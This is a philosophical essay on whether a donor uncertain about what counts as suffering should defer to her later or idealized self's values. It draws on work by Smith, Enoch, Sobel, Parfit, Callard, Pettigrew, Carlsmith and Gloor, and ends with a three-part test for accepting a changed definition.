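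According to *Swimming Upstream*, which argues that his analysis fails, Michael Smith holds that to say a person has a reason to do something is just to say that her ideally rational self would want her to do it. Smith also thinks that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If he is right, the donor's ideal self would agree with everyone else's, and the definition they agreed on would hardly differ in practice from an independent truth.

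Lewis's and Smith's accounts suit the donor better than Railton's. Railton uses A+ to define A's own good, but the donor wants to know what to reduce in other creatures. Her ideal self could, without contradiction, want her to give up some of her own good to help the hens.

### Copying an ideal self and taking her advice

In Railton's account, A+ forms desires about what A should want, because an ideal person's own desires would often be a bad guide. The donor's ideal self would never pay for research on whether insects feel anything, since she would already know. If the donor copied her ideal self, she wouldn't pay for the research either, although she may badly need the results. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. A theorist commits it by explaining a fact about someone by what would be true under certain conditions, while overlooking that those conditions would change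 the fact.

Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, recounts an example from Smith. A man loses a game of squash so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. His ideal self would feel no rage and would walk over to shake her hand. But the real man might hit her if he tried that, so his ideal self would advise him to leave the court politely. Smith calls doing what the ideal self would do the "example model" and doing what it would advise the "advice model". He thinks the advice model fits our idea of a reason better.

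Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that my informed self can't want me to have a desire that it would be irrational for me to have. I must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so what my informed self can reasonably want for me depends on what she could reliably convey to me. Suppose the donor's ideal self accepts a definition because of an argument that the donor couldn't follow. The ideal self might not advise the donor to use that definition. She might instead give the donor a cruder rule that the donor could apply without mistakes, such as to protect any animal that will give up food to avoid an injury.

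This affects the conclusion of the five-step argument, because even if the ideal self's definition is correct, it doesn't follow that the donor should act on it while she understands so little of it.

### Enoch's challenge

In *Why idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic problem for the constitutive reading. A person who wants to know the time has reason to replace her watch's battery or clean its mechanism, because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. If the time were whatever her watch showed, any reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. Enoch argues that the same is true of desires. If the donor's verdict makes a definition right, it is unclear why the verdict has to come from someone better informed. And if being better informed makes her more likely to get the right answer, something other than her verdict must make it right.

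One argument for using idealized desires instead of actual ones is that the theory then gives more plausible results. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks a good theory also needs a rationale, since many different theories could give plausible results. Another argument is that people already idealize, as when someone who is unsure whether she would like a job tries to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they assume that whether the job is good doesn't depend on their desires. He concedes that a philosopher who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value is in a better position to defend idealizing.

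Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, offers a different rationale. Suppose testers want to find someone's favourite ice cream. They clean her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. They don't need to know which flavour she likes best, or to believe that she ought to like one of them. They aim to show her accurately what each flavour tastes like, and her liking then determines which is her favourite. Sobel thinks full information likewise serves to show someone accurately what each option would be like. This is an independent fact to get right, but it is not a fact about value.

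Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture isn't really for the thing the person gets. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Similarly, the donor may want to pay for cage-free housing because she pictures hens in a meadow, but the campaign would move them to a crowded barn. If her goal depends on her desires at all, it is natural to give more weight to the ones she would have after seeing the barn.

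Enoch had also assumed that theories based on desire should start from people's actual desires, because otherwise a person's good might be alien to her. Sobel answers that a visitor doesn't find it alien to ask locals which restaurants she would enjoy. Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's answer supports only part of premise 2. The donor could train in meditation and learn what it is like to have an ache she doesn't mind. But if an insect recoils without feeling anything, there is no experience for her to learn about, and a perfect forecast would leave her as undecided as before. The ice-cream test also doesn't explain why her later self should be better at reasoning, since a person can prefer pistachio without reasoning well. Sobel mentions another rationale that might explain this, which is that desires formed with knowledge of all the facts are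 less arbitrary because reason has influenced them as far as it can. He sets it aside because the best-known theories don't seem to rely on it.

People may also be unable to have the perfect forecast. Sobel himself had argued in earlier work that someone who has already had many first kisses, if that were possible, could no longer know what a first kiss is like for a person who has never kissed anyone. Murphy (1999) reports Sobel's related worry that the limitations a theorist removes from the ideal self are part of what lets us value things. The same problem arises with suffering, since Cassell's patients suffered more when they didn't know what was causing their pain, and a self who knew everything could never be frightened in that way.

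In further reply to Enoch, Jurjako says he is willing to revise the ordinary idea of a reason, as some philosophers revised the ordinary idea of colour when vision science suggested that colours depend partly on the people who see them. He also doubts that this is necessary, because surveys suggest that many people don't clearly believe in independent moral truths. He thinks idealizing is justified because a person must be able to be wrong about her reasons, and the gap between her actual and her ideal responses makes this possible.

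Attila Tanyi, one of Jurjako's critics, thinks the comparison with colour fails because reasons might lose their authority if they depended on us, whereas nothing important changes if greenness does. The worry seems even more pressing for suffering, since a hen's agony would surely be bad even if the donor didn't care about it. But the constitutive reading can accept this, because it can be a view about what the donor's goal covers and leave open what makes agony bad for the hen.

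A simpler response to Enoch is to give up idealizing altogether. In an example from Bernard Williams, a woman who wants a gin and tonic is about to drink from a glass without knowing it contains petrol. Regan Reitsma, another of Jurjako's critics, says her actual desire explains why she shouldn't drink it, because petrol won't satisfy her desire for gin. Likewise, the donor would have an actual desire to reduce suffering, and would need information only to learn how to satisfy it. This works when she asks whether a campaign will help hens, but not when she asks whether the meditator's ache is part of what she wants to reduce, because her actual desire may not settle that.

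Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in such a theory. The donor's case supports him. She could idealize to find out what hens feel, which Sobel's rationale justifies. She could also idealize to extend her concern to cases it doesn't yet cover, but that needs a justification nobody has clearly given.

### Deferring to one's future credences

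The evidential reading avoids Enoch's challenge, because on that reading there is an independent truth to track. It raises the question of how far a person should trust her own later opinions. Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict answer in *Belief and the Will* (1984), known as the reflection principle. If C is a person's credence in some claim A, then:

C_now(A, given that C_later(A) = r) = r

If she supposes that she will later have a credence of r in A, then her credence in A now, on that supposition, should also be r. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might later have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

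Suppose the donor plans to study suffering for five years. She thinks there is a 60% chance that she will end up with a credence of 0.9 that suffering is felt unpleasantness, and a 40% chance that she will end up at 0.2. The weighted average is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62

Her credence is now 0.5, so by her own forecast she is too sceptical. She should either raise it to 0.62 or change the forecast.

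Van Fraassen argued that if a bookmaker knew how someone broke the principle, he could offer her a series of bets, each of which she would accept, that together guaranteed her a loss. This argument is less convincing for definitions than for horse races, since nobody could settle a bet on what suffering is. But the principle is plausible even without the betting argument. Someone who expects the evidence to persuade her on balance has no good reason to wait before being persuaded.

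The principle gives her little help with this year's donation. She doesn't yet know which conclusion she will reach, so she can defer only to the average of those she might reach, and she must still choose between projects under uncertainty. Deferring makes more difference to what she does with the money she keeps.

Van Fraassen's reflection principle also has counterexamples. In 1991 David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people almost certain they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it may expect to be 99% confident in an hour that she can fly. According to the principle, she should be just as confident now, supposing that this will happen. That is absurd, because she knows that the drug, not any ability to fly, will cause the belief.

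In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), R. A. Briggs defends a restricted principle that avoids such cases. Roughly, a person should defer to her later credences if she is certain that she will form them by responding correctly to true evidence, without forgetting anything relevant. On this version, the later self has authority because of how she reached her view, not because she comes later.

This restriction is fairly easy to apply to factual questions. If new experiments on pain persuade the donor that hens feel very little, she has learned something, but she should trust the change much less if she changes her mind because her new employer sells eggs. The restriction is harder to apply to values. Someone who spends a month caring for dying hens may come home convinced that nothing matters more. The experience may have shown her something she had not appreciated, or it may have overwhelmed her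 judgement as the drug would. To tell which, the donor would need a view about what counts as evidence that something matters, and people who disagree about suffering often disagree about that too.

### Moral deference and deference to physicists

Even if the later self is reliable, some philosophers would object to deferring to her about values. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, notes that most people see nothing wrong with believing a physics professor about physics, but feel uneasy about someone who believes capital punishment is wrong only because a moral expert said so. Covaci quotes Robert Howell's example of an imaginary app, Google Morals, that answers any moral question correctly. A user who wants a steak but is concerned about animal suffering could look up what to do. Many people think something would be wrong with relying on the app.

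In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen thinks the problem with moral deference is mainly how long it lasts. If a friend tells you how far arctic foxes roam in Kamchatka, you can go on believing it for twenty years on her word alone. If she tells you that hunting them to extinction is wrong, you can reasonably believe her at first, but it would be disappointing if her word were still your only reason twenty years later. Knutzen accepts that people should sometimes defer, especially when a decision is urgent and someone else is better placed to judge. He thinks there is always a presumption against deferring on moral matters, but that other reasons can outweigh it.

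Enoch, the best-known defender of moral deference, argues that a person who refuses to defer to someone more likely to judge correctly takes an unjustified risk of doing wrong. This fits his challenge to ideal-self theories, because he believes there are independent moral truths for a moral expert to know.

Some of the unease about deference doesn't carry over to the donor, because part of what she wants to know is ordinary fact. She can defer to a biologist about whether a hen's nerves carry pain signals, just as she would defer to a physicist. Whether an unfelt recoil matters is a question about values, but unlike the user of Google Morals, she will rely on somebody else's reasons only until her later self, if all goes well, understands them. This largely meets Knutzen's worry about beliefs that people keep for decades on another person's word.

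Covaci's own objection is harder to answer. She argues that repeated deference is bad, though not always wrong overall, because people who defer instead of deliberating don't exercise or develop their capacity to deliberate. She thinks this applies to some deference outside morality too. If the donor stops thinking about suffering because she expects her later self to work it out, her later self will have had no practice. Premise 2 will then be false because the donor relied on it. At fifty she may be no wiser than she was at forty, and may be tempted to defer again until sixty.

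### Callard on aspiration

The donor therefore has to work towards the later self's understanding without yet having it. That can seem irrational, because she can't give the reasons that would justify the result. Agnes Callard defends such efforts in *Aspiration* (2018). She uses the word for the process of trying to acquire a value that one knows one doesn't yet fully appreciate.

One of Callard's examples is a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't love classical music but wants to, and suspects there is more in it than she can hear. She sees enough in the music to have a reason to enrol, but too little to do without the class. To keep herself listening, she may promise herself a treat at the end or work for a good grade. Callard calls her reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a value she hasn't acquired. They combine something she can grasp now, such as the grade,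 with the value of the music itself, which she can't yet fully grasp. She can act rationally on such reasons if she admits that her grasp of that value is inadequate and tries to improve it.

Callard contrasts aspiration with ambition, which aims at something a person can already appreciate, such as wealth. She holds that the later self makes sense of the earlier one's efforts. The student was trying to become someone who appreciates the music, and only that person can fully explain what the effort was for.

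Much of Callard's account fits the donor. She knows that burns patients suffer, suspects that her concern should reach further, and can't yet say how far. She could visit egg farms, read the arguments between Brady and Corns, and talk to people with chronic pain. Her wish to spend her money well is a reason to do so that she can grasp now. The account also answers Covaci's objection, since an aspirant works to become a better judge instead of waiting for one.

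But the music student has teachers who already love music and largely agree about which pieces are worth hearing. The donor's teachers would be the defenders of rival definitions of suffering. Years with one of them might make her a skilled judge of disrupted agency, and years with another a skilled judge of unpleasant feelings. In either case, she would not have shown that what she had come to appreciate more fully was what she set out to reduce. If she aims only to understand suffering better, she avoids choosing a teacher in advance, but that aim gives her less guidance than a syllabus gives the student.

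The consequences of failure also differ. The student loses some evenings if she never learns to love Brahms, but if the donor learns to care about the wrong thing, most of the loss falls on the animals she might have helped.

The later self's approval also isn't enough to show that the process went well. People who become wine snobs or fanatics are often glad that they did. Callard shows that it can be rational for the donor to start trying to understand suffering better before she can say what success would be, but not that whatever the donor ends up valuing will deserve her trust.

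### The strongest version

The constitutive reading faces a difficulty because the theories of Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Smith concern an ideal self, or at least a self in ideal conditions, and the donor will never be that person. In ten years she will be somewhat better informed, possibly more tired, and still wrong about some things. So even if her ideal self's verdict would make a definition right, the verdict she actually reaches can only be evidence of what the ideal verdict would be.

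This suggests a way to combine the two readings. The donor's concern for suffering may already settle more cases than she can work out today. If so, there is a fact about her idealized values, in Gloor's sense, and she can be mistaken about it. Her later self's definition is good evidence of that fact if the later self reached it by learning and by correcting errors the donor would recognize as errors. The donor should then give that definition more weight than her present guesses, and less if she can see that something other than learning produced it.

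This version is stronger than the purely evidential one because it doesn't depend on an independent moral truth about suffering. It also explains why the judge should be the donor's own later self, since a wiser stranger might be a poor guide to what she cares about. It is stronger than the purely constitutive one because it allows that a tired or biased later self can be wrong. Enoch's challenge still applies, but Sobel's defence supports the part that relies on better information. The weakest part is the assumption that her concern already settles the case. If it doesn't, her later self would be choosing a definition rather than discovering one.

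The argument gives her reason to study the question now, keep some money for later and write down the cases that first moved her, but it doesn't support promising to accept whatever she later concludes.

This version depends on premise 3, because if a later self has lost the donor's concern, her conclusions are no evidence of what that concern covers. But premise 3 is in tension with premise 1. If the donor's concern isn't tied to any description, she can't check whether her later self still has it by comparing their descriptions. She could require that her later self still be moved by the burns patient, but people with very different concerns would pass that test. Callard's example of the student makes the problem worse, because the student ends up with a value she didn't have at the start, and we call that growth. If the later self concludes that an insect's unfelt recoil matters as much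 as a burn, the donor can't tell from that conclusion alone whether her concern has grown or been replaced.

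## When a change of values is not a correction

A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. By middle age he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him revoke the document.

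The example comes from Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). Most people think that someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. One exception is a smoker who has made a friend promise never to give him cigarettes. If he later begs for one, he can't release his friend, because addiction clouds his judgement. But Parfit supposes that nothing clouds the older Russian's judgement. The wife might still believe she is bound, because she made her promise to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists. Parfit thinks a person's survival, like a nation's, is a matter of degree. It depends on how strongly memory, intention and character connect the person over time, so we can sometimes describe a life more accurately as a series of selves.

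Suppose someone offers the donor a pill that would remove her concern for others. She would keep her memory and intelligence, and could still tell who was suffering, but she wouldn't mind. She would never regret taking the pill. In *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?*, Tomasik mentions a similar pill, an example he attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It would make Gandhi want to murder people, and Gandhi refuses it because he finds that change abhorrent now.

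The argument for accepting a later self's definition depends on that self still having the donor's concern. The Russian lost his concern through ordinary ageing, so the donor can't assume that she will keep hers.

### What makes the change a loss

The Russian and the donor who took the pill may not have made any factual mistake. Their later selves may also be content, so we can't use regret to tell whether the change was a correction. But a change of values is not always a loss. If the donor were indifferent to hens because of never having seen one in a cage, the donor would be glad to lose that indifference.

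Suppose the Russian had learned that peasants on a neighbouring estate lost their land to moneylenders within a year. If he then kept his own estate but let the peasants farm it rent-free, he would still be pursuing what he wanted when he was young, and his younger self could accept his reason for changing the plan. Neither would be true if he kept the estate because he had come to enjoy being rich.

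This suggests that a change is a correction if the earlier self could recognize the reasons for it, and value drift if she could not. The pill clearly causes drift, because it changes her values without any reasons for her to recognize.

One could object that this standard favours the earlier self. The older Russian may think the young man was naive, and he may be right. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) quotes a later version of the example, in which the young man asks his wife to regard the older one as his "corrupted later self". In Parfit's 1973 version, he says only "later self". The word "corrupted" assumes that the change is for the worse, which is what the two selves disagree about. But the donor has to decide now whether to trust her later self, and she can only judge by her current values. She can be fair by considering her later self's reasons without agreeing in advance to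 accept them.

Beck also objects that if the older Russian really is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away land that the older man would inherit. According to Parfit, a person can bind only her present self by a promise. Beck adds that the wife will have changed too after twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by her own promise. The older man keeps many of the young man's memories and traits, so he may keep some right to release her. These objections make it doubtful that the Russian could bind his later self. They are less serious for the donor, who already has her money and can give it away or put it in trust today.

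### Extreme happiness and paperclips

Tomasik gives preventing extreme suffering far more weight than creating happiness. He says his strongest reason is how he reacts when he imagines someone burning alive. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks this reaction may be biased. In animals that evolved, the worst pains are probably more intense than the best pleasures, because a deadly injury reduces an animal's chances to reproduce by more than a single mating increases them. Artificial minds need not have this imbalance. Shulman suspects that if Tomasik were fully informed and had experienced both extremes, he would give happiness more weight.

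Tomasik agrees that experiencing extreme happiness would probably change his priorities, but he denies that this would show they were mistaken. He thinks happiness is largely a motivation to stay in one's present state, and someone who had felt that motivation overwhelmingly would probably keep some of it afterwards. Similarly, if scientists rewired his brain to feel an intense drive to make paperclips, he might go on caring about paperclips. The same could happen with patriotism or sadism. So he thinks he probably would care more about happiness after experiencing it, but he finds this almost trivial and sees no reason to seek the change.

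The comparison with paperclips depends on his account of happiness. If happiness is mainly a motivation, experiencing more of it is mainly a change of motivation. But if it has a felt quality, as Rawlette believes, a person who has never felt extreme happiness lacks information about it, whereas a person can know what paperclips are like without having a drive to make them.

Tomasik's argument also applies to his own concern about extreme pain. He had severe inflammation of the oesophagus as a teenager, and thinks this may partly explain why such pain matters so much to him. If a year of bliss would only alter his motives, a critic could say his illness did the same. He accepts this, and says our moral views are biases we choose to keep. But if someone saw little point in anaesthetics because they had never been in severe pain, most people would think they were missing something. If pain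 would teach this person something, it is hard to say that happiness would teach Tomasik nothing.

His warning is still useful, because one experience can both inform and change a person. He compares the brain to a computer that a video file can take over by exploiting a flaw, although the file is only data. He welcomes better figures on the number of wild animals and rejects brainwashing. Growing older and meeting new people fall in between, and so would training in meditation if the donor did it to study the meditator's case. After ten years she might no longer mind her own aches, and might also conclude that an ache nobody minds isn't suffering. She would have learned what such an ache is like, but the training would also have weakened the reaction that made her wonder about it.

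### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences like these transformative. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the two kinds of change she means. Someone who tastes durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time learns what it is like and how much she values it, which she could not have known before. Becoming a parent also changes what someone cares about most, and other parents cannot tell her beforehand what it will be like to be the person she becomes.

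Paul (2019) imagines an invitation from Dracula to become a vampire. A human can't know what it is like to be a vampire, however much they learn about vampires. If vampires all say they are glad they accepted, they may be right that it was a good choice, or the bite may just have given them values that make them glad.

Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, separate two problems for rational choice. First, a person whose choice depends partly on the value of her own future experience can't predict that value well. Second, if she foresees that her preferences will change, it is unclear whether she should choose by her present preferences alone. The donor largely avoids the first problem, because she is trying to improve the lives of patients and hens, not her own. But she still has to decide whether to choose by her present preferences alone.

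Paul argues that people can make personal choices by deciding whether they want to discover what a new life would be like. *Choosing to be changed* argues that deciding on that basis alone would be a mistake, and the donor's case supports this. She may be curious about what indifference feels like, but curiosity would be a poor reason to take the pill, since patients and hens would be worse off if she did.

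### Averaging the selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give weight to their past, present and future values together. He considers a woman deciding whether to join the police, who knows that the job would lead her to value conformity more than she does now. On his proposal, she should score each option by the values of each of her selves and take a weighted average:

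G(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + …

Here u₁(a) is how good option a is by the first self's values, and w₁ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the Russian is a socialist for ten years and a contented landowner for thirty. The young man scores giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, and the older man does the reverse. If every year counts equally, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75:

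- Giving it away: 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 0 = 2.5
- Keeping it: 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 10 = 7.5

The older man's values prevail because he holds them for longer. The values the donor would have after taking the pill might prevail for the same reason, if he or she would live contentedly for decades afterward.

Pettigrew doesn't require every year to count equally, so the donor could give less weight to selves who have little in common with her present one. But the weights then determine whether she should take the pill, and she needs some other way to choose them.

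Bricker (2014) calls a person prudent if he acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want. Such a person therefore also tries, where possible, to make himself want what he gets. It may be sensible for someone who can't afford a bigger house to learn to want the one he has. But a donor who wants less suffering could do just as well by this standard if he stopped caring, and the hens would be no better off. Bricker does not say that it is rational to be prudent in this sense.

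Averaging also doesn't answer the donor's question. If her present self thinks an unfelt recoil doesn't matter and her later self thinks it does, averaging their views gives a compromise that doesn't show whether either is mistaken.

### Carlsmith on idealized values

The donor's real later self may have drifted, so the donor could appeal to an ideal self instead, as Railton, Lewis and Smith do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once thought such theories were probably right. He now doubts that an ideal self can supply an authoritative standard, and has three main criticisms.

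One problem is that the theory may be circular, because it needs a procedure for making a self ideal and someone has to choose the procedure. Even giving the self full information may not be neutral. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists, who then believe it showed them a better way to live. Someone has to decide whether an altruist's ideal self must have read it. If the donor leaves that decision to her ideal self, she must already know which self is ideal, just as a committee that picks the best voting method by a vote under the best method must already know which method is best.

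If the donor requires only that her ideal self approve of how it was made, she does not rule out brainwashing. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, because it leads to more paperclips. If the donor instead uses the procedure she prefers today, she cannot discover that her preference was a mistake. She could add a check on the procedure, but that check might also be mistaken, and Carlsmith sees no natural place to stop adding checks.

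A reader of Carlsmith's argument suggested avoiding the circle by taking small steps. The donor could begin with changes she would obviously trust, such as more sleep, more time and freedom from threats. Each improved self would then choose the next step. This is good practical advice, but the same reader acknowledged that the obvious improvements soon run out. The donor would still have to decide, for instance, whether to read the novel.

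Another suggestion is to use whatever methods of reasoning work in science, where we can check the answers. Carlsmith asks why those methods should carry over to values. Scientists may prefer simple theories because the truth is often simple. But if the ideal self's verdict makes a value right, there is no independent truth for a simple theory of values to match.

Carlsmith objects that different ideal versions of one person might disagree, which would make her ideal values indeterminate. A person's eventual values may depend on which books she read first or whom she met. Tomasik considers a procedure in which thousands of copies of a person have different experiences and then advise the original. He expects their advice to depend on details such as how many copies had felt extreme happiness.

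Sobel and Rosati gave related objections to the idea of a single fully informed self, which requires a person to know from the inside what very different lives are like. Sobel considered two ways she could learn this. If she lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones, as in his example of the first kisses. If she forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, her reaction to so many memories at once might not be a reliable judgement of any of the lives. Rosati emphasized that a person's character affects what she can appreciate in a life. A timid person and a bold one may learn different things from the same facts about mountaineering, and no single character can appreciate everything.

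These objections target theories of a person's own good. They apply to the donor only to the extent that she must know what it is like to be a battery hen or a dying patient. But if suffering is felt unpleasantness, she may have to know this, and perhaps no human character is suited to appreciating a hen's life.

Carlsmith considers two replies. The first is that most reasonable procedures may lead to roughly the same values after enough reflection, though nobody has shown this. The second is that disagreement between ideal selves may be tolerable. Carlsmith says none of the ideal selves he can plausibly imagine would spend his resources on eating bricks. The donor could similarly be sure that ignoring burns patients would be a mistake, even if her ideal selves disagreed about the meditator. The second reply works well for clear cases but doesn't settle contested ones like the meditator's.

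Carlsmith's last criticism is that the theory makes people passive. Suppose a woman believes she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. Under the theory, she should now do what a fully informed person in her position would do. But she is that person, so the theory gives her no guidance, and at some point she has to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create their own values, and can't just discover them by predicting what they would think under other conditions. An ideal self can be a useful adviser, but it has authority over a person only if she grants it. When a friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith's answer was that the friend could refuse to become one.

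If no standard guides a person's choice of values, the choice may look arbitrary. Carlsmith admits he has no complete answer to this, but he doubts that the choice is like picking at random between two identical tins of soup, because the person isn't indifferent between the options. One reader saw no need for an answer, because everyone starts from desires and instincts they didn't choose. Another thought the ideal-self theory might still serve as a placeholder until philosophers understand morality better. This would suit the donor if there is a truth about suffering that philosophers might discover, but it would give her little guidance in the meantime.

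For the donor, Carlsmith's conclusion holds only where her concern is unsettled. She doesn't need to create an answer about the burns patient, though she may need to create one about the meditator. She shouldn't decide that hens feel nothing, because whether they feel anything is a question of fact.

### Evidence on reflection and personal change

Carlsmith's worry that conclusions may depend on the order in which people learn things is partly empirical. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested it in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They gave professional philosophers and other academics several versions of the trolley problem, in which one person's death would save five, and varied the order. They also tested whether wording mattered, using a version of a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original,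 a disease threatens 600 people. 72% of participants preferred a programme that would save 200 people for certain to a gamble, but only 22% did when Tversky and Kahneman described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die.

Order and wording affected the philosophers at least as much as the other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about different versions of the case and ways of describing it. This didn't reduce either effect. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the issues or said they had already held a stable opinion.

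Brief reflection during the questionnaire didn't help, but the experiment didn't test the effect of years of study. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?* (2016) that the way a case is presented changes too few answers to make moral intuitions generally unreliable. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, but in some cases they did slightly better than the laypeople, so training may help a little. The donor still can't treat her later self's expertise, or her feeling of having a settled view, as proof that order and wording didn't influence her.

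People may also fail to foresee how much they will change. For *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and asked others to predict how much theirs would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older reported. On average, people also said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

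Part of this gap may not be an illusion. Suppose a woman rates her interest in tradition at 5 and expects it to move by two points, but doesn't know in which direction. Her best single forecast is still 5, so a researcher who compares the two ratings will record that she predicted no change. The 40-year-olds can report a change of two points because they know which way they changed. People may also misremember their past, but Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results for personality with a study that had followed people for about ten years, and concluded that poor prediction explained the gap better than poor memory.

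Newer work suggests that the gap between how much people say they have changed and how much they expect to change varies by culture. In *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (2022), Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found a larger gap among Americans than among Japanese. The Americans also tended to view their past more negatively. These findings make it less likely that the gap simply measures how badly people everywhere predict their own future.

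None of these studies followed people who had a strong moral commitment to see whether they kept it. They give the donor a reason to doubt her feeling that she has finished changing, but she can't use them to estimate how likely she is to stop caring about hens.

### Open-minded and conservative reflection

Since reflection can correct a person's values or distort them, she has to decide how much of her thinking to open to it. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a range of strategies. The most open-minded is to learn as much as possible and put off forming convictions. The most conservative is to protect existing convictions and reflect only on what they leave open. Gloor thinks either extreme is a bad idea for nearly everyone. Even an open-minded person has to become more conservative at some point, or she will never reach a conclusion.

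Gloor argues that reflection requires judgement calls from the start, even for someone who stays open-minded for as long as possible because it seems safer. He imagines an ideal place to think, such as a mansion by a lake with an AI adviser and simulated experiments. Someone there would still have to decide whom to invite, whether to alter her mind, and in what order to study the arguments. He asks why, if she trusts herself to make these decisions, she shouldn't also trust some of her moral convictions.

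The mansion could also distort her values. Time outside has stopped, so no patients are waiting for help, and she might lose the urgency that made her care about them. Some arguments might persuade her by exploiting a weakness in human minds. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people give up all their other values to eat more of it, and feel as if they had been convinced of a moral theory about sweets.

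In a reply to Carlsmith, Gloor said that reflection matters to a person in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to change her mind. Someone who is very uncertain has almost nothing to lose, but the firmer a person's convictions are, the more she risks by submitting them to a process she doesn't fully understand. If she already cares about something worth fighting for and reflection replaces it, that is a loss by her present values.

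This is right about what is at risk, but firm convictions can also be terrible. Harman's slaveholder was confident that he should beat his slaves. By his own values he had a great deal to lose from reflection, though it could have helped the slaves enormously. Gloor requires more than confidence. He points to past moral progress as a reason to expect further surprises, and he thinks it reasonable to form convictions early if a person understands the alternatives well, for example if she can state a rival view so accurately that its supporters would take her for one of them. But the slaveholder could perhaps have recited the abolitionists' arguments, so this requirement doesn't rule out every bad conviction.

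A commenter asked Gloor how anyone could keep a conviction without refusing to hear arguments against it. Gloor answered that a conviction is only an opinion that people feel very confident they won't give up, and that they may occasionally be wrong about this.

The donor can be conservative about some questions and open-minded about others. She is certain that burns patients suffer and that this matters, so she has little to gain from a process that might make her doubt it. She has much more to gain by being open-minded about hens, insects and the meditator.

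### A test for a later definition

The donor can now say when she should accept a definition from her later self. It should meet three conditions:

1. **It keeps the clear cases, and she still cares about them.** The definition must count untreated burns, the panic of someone who can't breathe and a parent's grief as suffering. The later self must also be willing to give up something of her own to prevent them. Without this requirement, the donor who took the pill would pass, since she could still classify every burn correctly.
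2. **Nothing produced it that would have worked equally well for a false definition.** This disqualifies drugs, exhaustion, a salary that depends on the answer, and pressure from friends who have already made up their minds.
3. **Her present self could follow the reasons.** The later self should be able to explain the change, step by step, to someone who still has the donor's present concern and has not been through the same experiences. That person need not agree immediately, but she should be able to see why each step counts in favour of the conclusion.

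The clear cases should still count as suffering after changes that plainly don't matter, such as making the burns patient a stranger or someone the donor dislikes. The donor can drop an example if she learns a fact that would have excluded it from the start, for instance that a screaming man was an actor.

The condition on influences needs some care. Carlsmith discusses the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content, and points out that people come to love their home towns in this way, which few would call brainwashing. He also points out that some manipulation works only because of its content, as the egoist novel does. The home town case is not a serious problem for the donor, because an affection that depends on where she happens to live is a poor basis for deciding whether hens suffer. The novel is a better reason to also require the later self to explain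 herself. Saying only that the donor would understand after reading the book does not give the donor a reason.

Requiring an explanation still allows for changes of values that are hard to understand without experience, because the later self could describe what she saw on a farm or ask the donor to visit one. The donor can still defer to experts on the factual steps, but not on the step about what matters. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. This being says the patterns are probably not conscious but are a little like happiness, and that he can't explain their appeal. He might be right, but Carlsmith's present self would have no way to tell him from someone whose values had been replaced.

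Here is how the test applies to some changes the donor might go through:

| What changed her mind | Clear cases | Influence | Reasons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments suggest hens feel very little | Kept | Sound | She can follow them | Accept |
| A job with an egg producer | Kept | Disqualified | Possibly good | Ask someone without the job to check them |
| The pill | Recognized, but she no longer cares | Disqualified | None | Reject |
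| Ten years of meditation | Kept | Mixed | Partly clear | Give some weight |
| Extreme happiness, after which she would trade torture for bliss | Kept, but for sale | Mixed | Partly clear | Give little weight |

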